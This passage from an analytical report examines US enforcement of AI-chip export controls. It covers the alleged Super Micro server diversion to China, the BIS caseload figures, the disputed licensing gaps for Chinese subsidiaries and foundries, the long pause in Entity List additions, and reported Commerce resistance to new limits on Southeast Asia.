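The buyer spent the $2.5 billion on Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025. The only diversion figure prosecutors have given covers a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million of servers went to China. At the case's average price of about $31,000 a chip, that is roughly 16,000 chips.

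Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the buyer's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors say the conspirators set up replica servers for a company audit in August 2025 and used some of them again for a Commerce Department inspection that December.

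Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including obstruction of justice. He will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His plea supports the claim that a diversion scheme existed, but it doesn't prove that Liaw took part. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that the company had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defense (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

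Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. The company says that the alleged conduct broke its policies, that its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme, and that it is cooperating. Singapore is also investigating possible false declarations over server purchases. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation, which the company disputes.

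The FBI's involvement in the New York case is weak evidence that anyone had blocked BIS. A former law enforcement official told CBS News that the case "began as an export enforcement case" at BIS and only later went to the FBI, adding, "You don't normally bring a partner in unless you are really stopped up." But partners were normal in chip cases. BIS worked with the Pentagon's criminal investigators and Homeland Security in Florida, with Homeland Security and the FBI in Texas, and with all three in Georgia.

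The dates also complicate the story. Federal prosecutors in New York issued subpoenas on October 22, 2024, according to STL.News' *Super Micro Faces New Shareholder Investigation* (2026), which summarizes Super Micro's annual report. Lutnick didn't take office until February 2025. If the subpoenas were about exports, the Justice Department was already investigating before he could have obstructed it. But they may have been about something else, since the Securities and Exchange Commission asked for many of the same documents and investors were then suing over the company's financial results.

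Commerce was still inspecting the buyer's purchases in December 2025, so it hadn't abandoned the case. The inspectors could have been following their own leads or helping the FBI with a case it had taken over.

### Chip cases and other cases at BIS

A shortage of agents should have slowed chip cases about as much as other cases of similar difficulty, whereas an effort to protect Nvidia should have slowed them more. BIS's totals for 2025 don't show which explanation is right, because they mostly reflect investigations that began earlier.

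The alleged 50 or 60 stalled cases made up less than 2% of BIS's open cases and, at the average caseload, were the work of two or three agents. BIS could have frozen all of them without any visible effect on its totals. At that caseload, it could also have kept them going by reassigning a handful of people.

Chip cases are probably much harder than average, though. If each took ten times as much work as an average case, BIS would have needed 19 to 26 of its 150 agents for them. That would be a heavy commitment, but chip cases were supposed to be a priority. Peters told Congress in February 2026 that BIS had coped with thin resources by "focusing on priority areas of enforcement", and the first successes he cited were the chip arrests in Texas and Florida. BIS should therefore have dropped other cases before these.

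However, chip investigations may have led to charges about as often as other export investigations in 2025. Prosecutors announced three chip cases that year, equal to 5% or 6% of the 50 or 60 investigations that the CBS source described. BIS reported 162 indictments for all goods, or between 4% and 5% of its caseload. The comparison is crude, because BIS may count defendants instead of cases, and the three prosecutions may not have been among the 50 or 60. If chips were a priority, we would also expect a higher rate of charges.

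Comparing formal closures would be more reliable. No investigation under the first chip rule was more than 27 months old when Trump returned to office. At BIS's usual pace, it was therefore normal for a chip investigation to produce no news in 2025, but many closures that year would have been very unusual.

BIS has not published how many chip cases it had open in January 2025, how many it closed that year or why. To judge whether it closed unusually many, outsiders would also need the same figures for other cases of the same age. With 50 or 60 chip cases, the comparison could be fairly clear. If BIS closed 10% of comparable cases without action, we would expect five or six such closures among the chip cases, and 20 would be far more than chance could explain. The inspector general could get these figures from the case files. Senators could also ask Lutnick for them on December 17, and he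 would have little reason to refuse, since the totals wouldn't identify any company.

Counting only closed cases would miss those that agents kept open but stopped working on. To find those, auditors would have to check when an agent last worked on each file.

### Fines and prosecutions

All six chip cases are criminal, and BIS's list of fines for fiscal 2025 includes none described as involving advanced AI chips. If Commerce's leaders were blocking chip cases, we would expect this pattern, because prosecutors can continue a criminal case even if Commerce loses interest in it.

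But the same result can also have ordinary causes. Prosecutors handle willful smuggling, fines have little effect on front companies, and BIS often settles its side of a case alongside the criminal one. BIS's oldest chip cases would also only now be ending.

BIS can also act before it finishes an investigation. If it shows that a violation is imminent, it can issue a temporary denial order, which cuts a company off from American goods for up to 180 days at a time. None of the temporary orders that BIS listed for fiscal 2025 was described as involving advanced AI chips. An order against Super Micro's buyer in April 2025 might have stopped some of the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China over the following weeks.

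BIS may not have known enough by then. A public order would also have warned the suspects, and prosecutors may have preferred to let agents keep watching them. So the absence of such orders is suspicious but not conclusive. The evidence would be much stronger if agents had drafted orders against chip buyers and their superiors had refused to sign them. Nobody has said publicly whether that happened. Any drafts would be in BIS's files, which congressional committees can demand.

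STL.News reports that Super Micro routinely receives subpoenas and requests for information about its customers from BIS's Office of Export Enforcement, that several earlier requests remain open, and that nobody has told the company it is a target. So agents were still asking about chip buyers. The earlier requests could be open because agents abandoned the cases, had too much other work, or were still investigating. Super Micro's correspondence with BIS would show when the agency last followed up on each request, and Congress could subpoena that correspondence without Commerce's help.

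### BIS and the Justice Department

The Justice Department named BIS among the investigating agencies in at least four of the six prosecutions. In Texas, a special agent at BIS's San Antonio post who had joined in July 2024 swore to the evidence (Fox, 2025, *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*). The complaint is dated November 28, 2025, so at least one BIS agent was building a chip case late in the year when such investigations allegedly stalled.

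This contradicts the broadest version of the allegation, that BIS stopped all its chip work, but not a narrower one, that Commerce's leaders protected Nvidia's biggest customers. None of the 17 defendants is a major buyer of Nvidia chips. Most ran or worked with small trading companies, and in the Super Micro case prosecutors charged individuals, not the company. But large companies are also harder to prosecute, because the government has to prove that someone there knew about the violation.

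Once prosecutors were involved, some cases moved quickly. Hsu pleaded guilty five months after the last exports described in his case. Prosecutors charged the Georgia defendants about two years after their second attempt to buy servers. Both were much faster than BIS usually is. But the public sees only the cases that prosecutors have finished preparing, so any slow ones are still secret.

We can't tell from the speed of these prosecutions why other cases stalled at BIS. If BIS was short of agents, the FBI and Homeland Security would have supplied more. If its leaders were blocking cases, prosecutors would have taken those cases out of Commerce's control. Either way, the cases that prosecutors took up would have gone better than those BIS kept. The convictions in Texas show that investigators could solve at least some chip cases, which counts against the idea that smuggling is too hard to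 prove.

The reason for each referral to the FBI would be more revealing. An overworked agent would hand over large cases of every kind, probably with a supervisor's approval. An agent trying to get around Kessler would hand over mostly Nvidia cases and might put little in writing. To tell these motives apart, it would help to know how many cases BIS agents took to the FBI each month, what goods they involved and who approved the transfers. Lutnick doesn't control all of this information, because the FBI has its own record of when it opened each case.

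The Justice Department can also cause a case to stop at BIS. It asked Commerce's agents to pause their work on Megaspeed, according to RedState's *Commerce Paused Its Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026). Prosecutors may now have some of the other cases that "went away", and the Justice Department could disclose how many without naming a company. In the Super Micro case, agents may have to testify in March 2027 about when the FBI joined the investigation and what BIS had done by then.

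## Whether the gap for overseas Chinese subsidiaries was deliberate

Nobody in the argument over stalled investigations claims that smuggling chips into China was legal, but officials disagreed about whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could legally buy Nvidia's best chips without a license between May 2025 and May 2026. The text that forbade such sales was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had announced it would not enforce. BIS maintains that the sales were illegal throughout. *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some Trump officials and export control specialists privately disagreed.

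### How the requirement fell into doubt

The headquarters rule began in November 2023 as part of section 744.23 of the EAR. It covered two groups of chips, labeled ".a" and ".b" in the regulations. The ".a" group is the more powerful and includes the H200 and Blackwell chips. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) explains that a seller needed a license only if it had "knowledge", in the broad legal sense, that the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another listed country.

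In January 2025, BIS's AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for ".a" chips to section 742.6. That section now required licenses for these chips worldwide, so BIS no longer needed a separate provision for Chinese-owned buyers. BIS also dropped the knowledge condition, so a seller that shipped without a license broke the rule even if it did not know who owned the buyer. The requirement for ".b" chips stayed where it was.

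The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply. Two days before that deadline, BIS issued the non-enforcement notice, a press release that left the regulations unchanged. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) points out that BIS published two versions, writing in one that it had "announced" a rescission and in the other that it had "initiated" one.

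Section 744.23 therefore no longer covered ".a" chips, and BIS had told its staff not to enforce the rule that had put them in section 742.6. Companies widely understood that BIS would still require licenses for the 45 countries it had restricted since 2023, which included China and most of the Middle East. But BIS did not mention Chinese-owned buyers in the rest of the world. A server maker with an order from Alibaba's Malaysian subsidiary could conclude that it needed no license. Taken literally, the same reasoning meant that the server maker could sell the subsidiary a Blackwell chip without a license but would still need one to sell it a weaker ".b" chip.

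| From | Where the requirement for ".a" chips stood | Did the Malaysian subsidiary need a license? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Section 744.23 | Yes, if the seller had knowledge of the Chinese parent |
| January 2025 | Section 742.6, as part of a worldwide requirement | Yes |
| May 2025 | Section 742.6, under the non-enforcement notice | Disputed |
| May 31, 2026 | Section 742.6, with new guidance from BIS | Yes, and BIS says this had been true all along |
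| November 19, 2026 | Regulations rewritten, AI Diffusion Rule rescinded | Yes |

Nvidia could not use this reasoning for its own sales, because the Commerce Department had sent it a letter imposing a license requirement, a company official told Freifeld and Potkin (2026). AMD is also subject to its own controls. But customers usually buy these chips inside servers that other companies assemble, and the argument for a gap applied to those companies.

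### The guidance of May 31, 2026

At the end of May 2026, an unsigned paper dated May 29 spread quickly through the government. Hawkins's sources said its writers worked outside the administration. They warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened" and that the United States effectively had no restrictions left on Chinese companies' access to the most advanced AI chips. This was an exaggeration, since sellers still needed a license to ship the chips to China itself.

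BIS responded that Sunday with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It wrote that it had recently been asked whether it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for ".a" chips, and that "the answer is yes". BIS reasoned that the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the non-enforcement notice had covered only what that rule added.

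One difficulty with this reasoning is that BIS put the requirement in section 742.6, in text it wrote for the AI Diffusion Rule. Another is that GAO had called the notice a "blanket non-enforcement policy" 19 days earlier, saying that it in practice suspended the rule's licensing requirements. When BIS rescinded the rule in November, it wrote that the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That statement is compatible with the May guidance only if the headquarters requirement doesn't count as part of the rule that contained it.

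BIS also wrote that "bona fide operators" of data centers who otherwise followed the EAR could, until further notice, go on using, storing and servicing chips they already had. General Prohibition Ten of the EAR normally bars a company from using or servicing goods it knows were exported illegally. Hogan Lovells reads the guidance as suggesting that BIS would not apply that prohibition here.

According to Legis1 (2026), a service that tracks Congress, Republican Representative Bill Huizenga pressed Kessler in July 2026 about this concession, which appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips. BIS had a practical reason for the concession, because a data center's operator may not have known that the server maker needed a license. But BIS would have had little reason to offer it without thinking that some data centers might hold unlicensed chips.

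### How many chips companies bought

No one has published a count of these exports. A person in the chip industry "with deep supply-chain knowledge" told Freifeld and Potkin that hundreds of thousands of chips were exported that year. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) attributes a similar estimate to one source quoted by the *South China Morning Post*, who may be the same person. If the number was 200,000, the chips would have cost about $6 billion at the average price in the Super Micro case, and there would have been more than two-thirds as many of them as Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2025.

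Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had bought the chips "very likely at scale". *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, notes a surge in orders to Southeast Asia, and Tom's Hardware reports a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. Both increases include chips for American and Malaysian companies, which were building many data centers there at the time, so they don't show how many chips went to Chinese subsidiaries.

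Other evidence suggests a smaller number. Hawkins reported in June that it was unclear whether any such sales had taken place. Some companies had kept applying for licenses to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia, which they would hardly have done if they were sure no license was needed. An Nvidia spokesperson called the gap a "social media story" and said the company's partners had always acted as though it didn't exist, though Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so. Because renting was still legal, a cautious server maker could avoid the legal risk by selling to a Malaysian data center that served Chinese customers.

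Server makers know who ordered from them, and BIS can subpoena their sales records. It would take 25,000 eight-chip servers to hold 200,000 chips, so sales on that scale would be easy to find. Officials were already looking into whether companies had taken advantage of the gap when Hawkins's story appeared. BIS reminded sellers how to report their own violations. According to National Law Review (2026), this may signal that BIS expects companies to review their past shipments. Any reports they file would be confidential.

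None of the six chip-smuggling prosecutions concerns such a sale. Prosecutors would have to prove that the seller willfully broke the law, which would be difficult when officials in the same administration thought the sale was legal. BIS could impose a fine without proving knowledge, which section 742.6 doesn't require. But the seller could argue that it had no fair notice of the requirement, citing GAO's description of the non-enforcement notice. This problem affects enforcement whether or not the gap was deliberate.

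### The parallel gap for chip factories

The same notice also put in doubt a safeguard for foundries, the factories that make chips designed by other companies. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found that Taiwan's TSMC had made a key part of Huawei's Ascend AI processors, although Huawei had been under a strict US export ban since 2020.

Representative John Moolenaar (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Kessler in August 2026 that TSMC had produced roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. He said Sophgo had ordered the wafers as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

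Estimates of the total run to millions of dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip. Representative Young Kim, a Republican, put it at about 3 million. Some Huawei processors combine two dies, so the number of finished processors would be lower. The Commerce Department investigated TSMC, which could face a fine of $1 billion or more, Reuters reported in April 2025. Focus Taiwan's *Economics minister defends TSMC amid Huawei-linked fine report* (2025) reports that Taiwan's economics minister replied that TSMC abides by the law.

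The headquarters rule does little to prevent a scheme like this, because a front company can lie about both its owner and its chip. In January 2025 BIS therefore issued the foundry due-diligence rule, which requires a factory to presume that any logic chip it makes on a 16-nanometer or more advanced process is a restricted ".a" chip. The factory can avoid the license requirement in certain cases, for example if BIS has approved the designer or the factory has vetted the designer and reported the results.

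If a new company in Singapore asks TSMC to make such a chip, the foundry due-diligence rule requires TSMC to presume that it is a restricted ".a" chip. Section 742.6 requires a license to send a ".a" chip to Singapore, so TSMC must either vet the company or apply to BIS for a license. After BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide license requirement, TSMC still had to presume that the chip was restricted. The presumption had no effect, though, because a restricted chip could go to Singapore without a license. Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, said that BIS had arguably nullified the due-diligence rule without rescinding it.

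The practical effect may have been small. Moolenaar wrote that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the due-diligence rule. Miller & Chevalier (2026), a law firm, wrote in mid-2026 that the rule was still in effect. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC has sold out its most advanced processes through 2028, which would leave little capacity for a front company. But the Huawei dies used an older process, so that shortage wouldn't necessarily prevent a similar scheme.

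BIS didn't address the foundry question in its May 31 guidance. On June 8 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, warned Kessler that the gap "would substantially undermine every other restriction" on China's access to advanced computing, according to the Taipei Times (2026). An unnamed BIS official had told Hawkins that the agency was considering a public clarification.

On June 17 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026). It contains one question, about whether the May guidance also covers servers and other products that contain ".a" chips. The original file name began with "fdd", the usual abbreviation for foundry due diligence, and BIS later changed it. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out the change in a July 17 letter to Kessler published by the Senate Banking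 Committee (2026). She also cited a June 23 Politico report that Commerce had dropped tighter guidance for chipmakers. The file name alone proves little, since staff may have reused an old one, but together with the Politico report it suggests that someone drafted an answer on foundries and someone else decided against publishing it.

Moolenaar suggested two remedies in August. BIS could publish a short notice like the one of May 31, or it could formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate license requirement for foundries. BIS resolved the issue on November 19 with a new rule that requires factories to get a license to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized", according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS also narrowed the ways a factory can overcome the presumption, according to Morrison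 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Designers from Israel and some other countries can no longer qualify as authorized.

### BIS's position that there was no gap

Since May 31, BIS has denied that either gap existed. A spokesperson said the guidance merely clarified requirements "in place since 2023". The unnamed BIS official told Hawkins that any company that had shipped AI chips to a Chinese firm without a license, even before the guidance, had violated the controls.

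Kessler took the same position before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14, 2026. Young Kim asked him whether chip factories needed approval to make AI chips for companies that were outside the restricted countries but not approved by BIS. According to UDN's *美商務部次長：為中國空殼公司生產晶片違反規定*, a Taiwanese news report, he answered that supplying advanced AI chips to a front for a company in a restricted country was certainly a violation and that the United States could investigate it. He said the rules were clear and had no loophole.

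Kessler didn't answer Kim's question about what a factory must do before it knows who its customer is. He told her what happens if the customer turns out to be a front. Diverting TSMC's dies to Huawei was clearly illegal, but TSMC had made the dies before anyone caught the alleged diversion, which is why BIS wrote the due-diligence rule. Warren made a similar objection three days later, writing that Kessler had "failed to confirm" that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement the rule depended on.

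BIS's position has some support. National Law Review argues that the non-enforcement notice did not change any license requirement from before 2025. The government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda listed a plan to rescind only "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule's changes, as quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), so BIS seems to have intended to keep part of the rule. The license applications for Alibaba also show that some exporters believed the old requirement still applied.

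But companies have to follow what an agency publishes, and BIS hadn't published which portions it meant to keep. National Law Review itself describes "industry-wide confusion", and CM Trade Law (2026) says the May 2026 guidance closed an ambiguity that the notice had created. Trump officials spent a week arguing over what their own policy had been. A court may accept BIS's reading of the law, but a server maker reading the regulations in late 2025 would have had good reason to doubt that it needed a license.

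### Oversight or tolerance

The wording of the notice looks more accidental than deliberate. BIS was abandoning a complicated Biden rule two days before companies had to comply with it, and it had moved the older requirement into that rule only four months earlier. It had also lost some of its most experienced officials by then. Even Warren, a severe critic of Kessler, wrote that BIS had "inadvertently" removed the license requirement on which the foundry rule depended.

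BIS's other actions are also evidence against a plan to supply Chinese subsidiaries. On the day of the notice, it issued guidance that raised its expectations for how carefully sellers check their customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. It also kept the separate controls on Nvidia and AMD, the two companies that would have gained most if it had lifted them. Those controls may help explain the mistake, since officials could easily have assumed they covered the main sellers.

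It is harder to explain why BIS took more than a year to correct the notice. The guidance of May 31 is five paragraphs long, and BIS published it two days after the date on the anonymous paper. A lack of money or agents can't have caused the delay, and neither can the difficulty of inspecting data centers abroad. A shortage of experts might explain why nobody noticed the problem, but once someone did, correcting it took almost no work.

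One innocent reason to wait was that BIS expected to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Hawkins, the administration twice drafted rules that would have made both gaps irrelevant. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that on March 13, 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft that would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world. That weakened the reason to wait, but BIS took another 11 weeks to publish the guidance.

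Whether the delay was deliberate depends on when BIS learned of the problem. BIS wrote only that it had received questions "recently". The anonymous paper claimed, without evidence, that BIS had issued a "written advisory opinion" in spring 2026 confirming that a company needed no license to ship AI chips to Chinese customers in most countries. The BIS official said the claim was false. But when Hawkins asked whether BIS had confirmed the gap in any other written communication, the official said the agency was reviewing its records.

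The Commerce Department had at least one earlier occasion to notice the problem. At Warren's request, GAO asked it on December 15, 2025 to explain the legal status of the non-enforcement notice. The department's general counsel replied on January 30, 2026 that the notice only informed the public how it would use its discretion, and that not enforcing the rule would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". GAO's account of the reply mentions no exception for Chinese-owned buyers, though one would have helped the department answer the charge that it had a blanket policy. Its lawyers may not have mentioned one because GAO had asked about a different law, the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. Even so, the omission is more likely if the department had not thought about Chinese subsidiaries than if it was actively enforcing the requirement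 against them.

The evidence that BIS tolerated the gap is stronger for foundries. By June 8 at the latest, Kessler had a letter from two senators describing the gap, and in August Moolenaar told him that a short notice would fix it. BIS therefore knew about the problem for more than five months before it issued the November rule. Its leaders may have believed their own statement that no gap existed, or worried that a second clarification would look like a second admission. They may also have seen little urgency if TSMC was complying anyway. In any of these cases, they would still have chosen to leave the doubt in place.

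The subsidiary gap therefore most likely began as a drafting mistake in May 2025, which some officials and exporters noticed before BIS corrected it. Tolerance better describes the foundry gap after June 2026, but it remains unproved for the subsidiary gap before then. The White House probably did not deliberately tolerate the subsidiary gap, given its declared policy on Blackwell chips.

Warren has requested the records that would settle most of this. She asked for all letters, advisory opinions and other written communications in which BIS told a company, after May 13, 2025, whether it needed a license to ship AI chips to Chinese-owned buyers. A reply from autumn 2025 saying that a license was needed would strongly support BIS. A reply saying that no license was needed would show that someone at BIS knew about the gap and accepted it, and would protect the company that received it from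 punishment. Warren also asked for the quarterly reports that foundries must file under the due-diligence rule. If TSMC kept filing them after May 2025, the foundry gap probably had little practical effect.

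## Why Entity List additions stopped and new limits were delayed

When the senators wrote to Kessler about foundries in June 2026, BIS had not added a company to the Entity List for eight months. The last additions took effect on October 8, 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 19 parties in China, nine in Turkey and one in the United Arab Emirates. BIS accused all 29 of helping to supply Iran or armed groups that Iran backs, and listed none of them over AI chips.

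BIS next added companies on November 23, 2026, 411 days after its previous additions. In November, CBS News used the Federal Register date and cited a former official who said a full year had passed without additions, for the first time in 18 years. In December, it cited sources who put the gap at 18 months. That can't be right, because it would mean no additions since about May 2025, and BIS made two sets in autumn 2025. The "18 months" may be a slip for "18 years".

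The September date below comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), and the 2025 counts come from Miller & Chevalier.

| Date | Change to the Entity List | Time since previous additions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 82 additions, in two sets | n/a |
| September 16, 2025 | 32 additions | more than five months |
| October 9, 2025 | 29 additions, 19 of them in China | about three weeks |
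| November 10, 2025 | Removal of one Chinese company | n/a |
| November 23, 2026 | Seven additions, none in China | more than 13 months |

From 2018 to 2024, BIS added to the Entity List every 35 days on average, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026). At that pace, it would have published 11 more sets of additions during the pause. The gap between March and September 2025 was also unusually long, which matters for working out the cause.

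The Entity List becomes less useful when BIS stops updating it, because companies change their names. BIS listed Tenco Technology in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons, then had to amend the entry in 2022 and again in 2024 as the company renamed itself. BIS also relies on the list for most of its enforcement. Six of the seven enforcement actions in 2026 that Koren and Spicher had counted by late June involved violations of Entity List restrictions.

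For the most advanced AI chips, the pause did less damage than these figures suggest, because the headquarters rule already required a license to sell them to any Chinese company, listed or not. The damage was probably greatest with middlemen, since listing them would have warned every other supplier to stay away. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cites an unnamed source who said officials learned in 2025 of dozens of Chinese companies that had sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, but never listed them. A former Commerce employee also told CBS News that BIS officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia where Nvidia chips had been delivered, and that the department's directors did nothing. Commerce didn't respond to CBS.

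### What an addition costs

Adding a company to the Entity List is one of the easiest things BIS can do. It doesn't have to prove a violation or seek public comment, and the restriction can take effect at once. In the October 2025 rule, a single paragraph justifies listing ten Chinese companies whose parts had turned up in drones. Most of the remaining work on each company is recording its names, aliases and addresses.

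Most of the work of adding a company to the Entity List comes before publication, when analysts collect the evidence and persuade the other departments. In the most important cases, officials had already done this. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the End-User Review Committee had approved the AI company DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, and that Commerce never published the additions. One of them said that at least 75 were Chinese companies working on advanced chips, the machines that make them or AI models. When Reuters asked why it had published nothing, BIS didn't answer directly, but said it used the Entity List and other tools "on a daily basis" against bad actors.

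If this account is right, a shortage of money or staff can't explain the pause. Someone still had to draft the notice and get it cleared, but that wouldn't take more than a year. BIS's licensing division lost nearly a fifth of its staff, according to Bloomberg. If Entity List additions had fallen in proportion, BIS would have made about 370 a year, down from 465 in 2023. It made about 140 in 2025 and none in the first ten months of 2026.

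The government shutdown is no better an explanation. It lasted from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its last 29 additions during that time. BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), which removed a Chinese company, also took effect during the shutdown. A removal requires a unanimous vote, so the departments could still agree on changes.

Vacancies explain the halt somewhat better. In September 2025 Trump withdrew his nominee for assistant secretary for export administration, the post that oversees the list, according to Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions risks. The nominee, Landon Heid, was a China hawk. But BIS published additions two days later and again in October, so it could evidently add to the list without him.

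The stalled listings also show that Commerce can hold up a listing even when the other departments outvote it, because they can't publish one themselves. A department that loses a vote can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the president. No one has reported that Commerce appealed over the companies the committee approved for listing. By not publishing the listings, it got the result of a successful appeal without having to defend its position.

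### The trade truce

The truce with Beijing is the leading rival explanation, and the dates fit it well. China announced sweeping limits on rare earth exports on October 9, 2025, the same day the last Entity List additions appeared. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. Commerce then paused export control actions affecting China, according to Koren and Spicher, and suspended the Affiliates Rule. Reuters' sources said Kessler had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions.

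Officials were already holding back before the Busan truce. In May 2025 Commerce had a list of Chinese chipmakers ready, including CXMT, but some officials argued that adding them could upset trade talks, according to a *Financial Times* report described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration could add CXMT and other Chinese chipmakers*. The two governments had just agreed in Geneva to cut tariffs for 90 days. By late July BIS had still not acted on a related plan to list more of the chipmakers' subsidiaries, and the *Financial Times* reported, as Singh describes, that some officials were frustrated. CXMT was therefore left out of successive sets of additions for over a year, both before and after the truce.

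Senior officials openly described chip controls as something to trade. In July 2025 Lutnick told a reporter that "we put [the chips] in the trade deals with the magnets", according to a letter from Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. The same letter attributes the "negotiating chip" remark about the H20 to Bessent. Bessent later became Lutnick's main critic inside the cabinet, but in 2025 the two made much the same argument.

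Kevin Kurland, a longtime BIS official who left in December 2025, told Reuters that trade policy was overshadowing the Entity List. He may have reasons to criticize his successors, but Philip Luck, who studies supply chains at CSIS, also thought the pause in additions was letting American technology reach adversaries.

The truce with Beijing doesn't fully explain the halt, because BIS stopped listing companies in every country, not just China. Ten of the 29 additions in October 2025 were in Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, and the truce gave BIS no reason to spare a Turkish company that sent aircraft parts to Iran. If the truce were the only cause, we would expect perhaps a third of the usual additions to have continued.

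BIS may have found it hard to separate the two groups, since networks that supply Iran and Russia often run through Hong Kong. Reuters reports that several of the companies with pending listings were Chinese suppliers of Russian drones that came down in Poland. A bottleneck in Kessler's office could also have stopped the Turkish cases along with the Chinese ones. The truce therefore explains the Chinese part of the pause well, while bad management more likely explains the rest.

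### The delayed limits on Southeast Asia

BIS was also slow to limit sales to the countries through which smugglers were allegedly sending chips. When it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it promised a replacement. By July the administration was debating whether to write one at all, two industry sources told Semafor. Trump's AI Action Plan, published the same month, called for stronger enforcement against the diversion of AI computing power. In its regulatory plan for 2026, BIS promised to carry out the export control parts of the Action Plan and formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule by the end of September, but it missed that date by seven weeks.

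The six unnamed sources who told Caputo and Curi that Lutnick had resisted Trump's decisions dated the three approvals to May, August and November 5, 2026, and said that nothing followed the first two. After the May approval, Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the director of national intelligence and White House officials pressed Lutnick and Kessler to act, but one source said the two "were refusing".

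On November 5 Marco Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser, met in the Situation Room with Bessent, Hegseth, Lutnick and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. The sources said Bessent asked Lutnick why his department had resisted, and the others sided with Bessent. Lutnick seemed to agree, then muttered that he needed to check with the president. Someone suggested doing it that day, and at about 5 p.m. they all went to the Oval Office.

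Trump phoned Elon Musk, who supported the controls. Lutnick warned of a trade war, and the others replied that Beijing was already doing the things he feared. Trump told them to go ahead. According to the sources, Lutnick said outside the room that he would "develop some options and come back", and the others told him the decision had been made. When Axios published the story six days later, Commerce had still not acted.

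Commerce spokesperson Kristen Eichamer denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and would not immediately comment on the other allegations. The White House and a spokesperson for Lutnick did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*.

Six sources are a lot for a story like this, and some of them heard the conversations themselves. But they describe everyone in the room except Lutnick as behaving well, so they may all have sided with his opponents. It is also unclear exactly what Trump approved. The sources mentioned "export controls" and action against suspicious companies, which could mean an Entity List addition, a new rule for whole countries, or both. If Trump approved only the general idea, Lutnick's offer to come back with options would be closer to normal staff work than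 to defiance.

Some later events support their account. Four days after the story, on Sunday, November 15, BIS released a rule that covered much of what Lutnick had reportedly resisted. In its press release, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department, which Bessent heads, and the National Security Council, whose staff Rubio runs. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets the wording as a sign that the departments were split over whether to issue the rule.

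### What the November rule does

The rule that BIS filed on November 16 requires licenses for advanced AI chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, and sets a separate license requirement for the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight notes that the Emirates requirement has an exception limited to transactions among preapproved companies. BIS had loosened other controls on the Emirates as recently as July.

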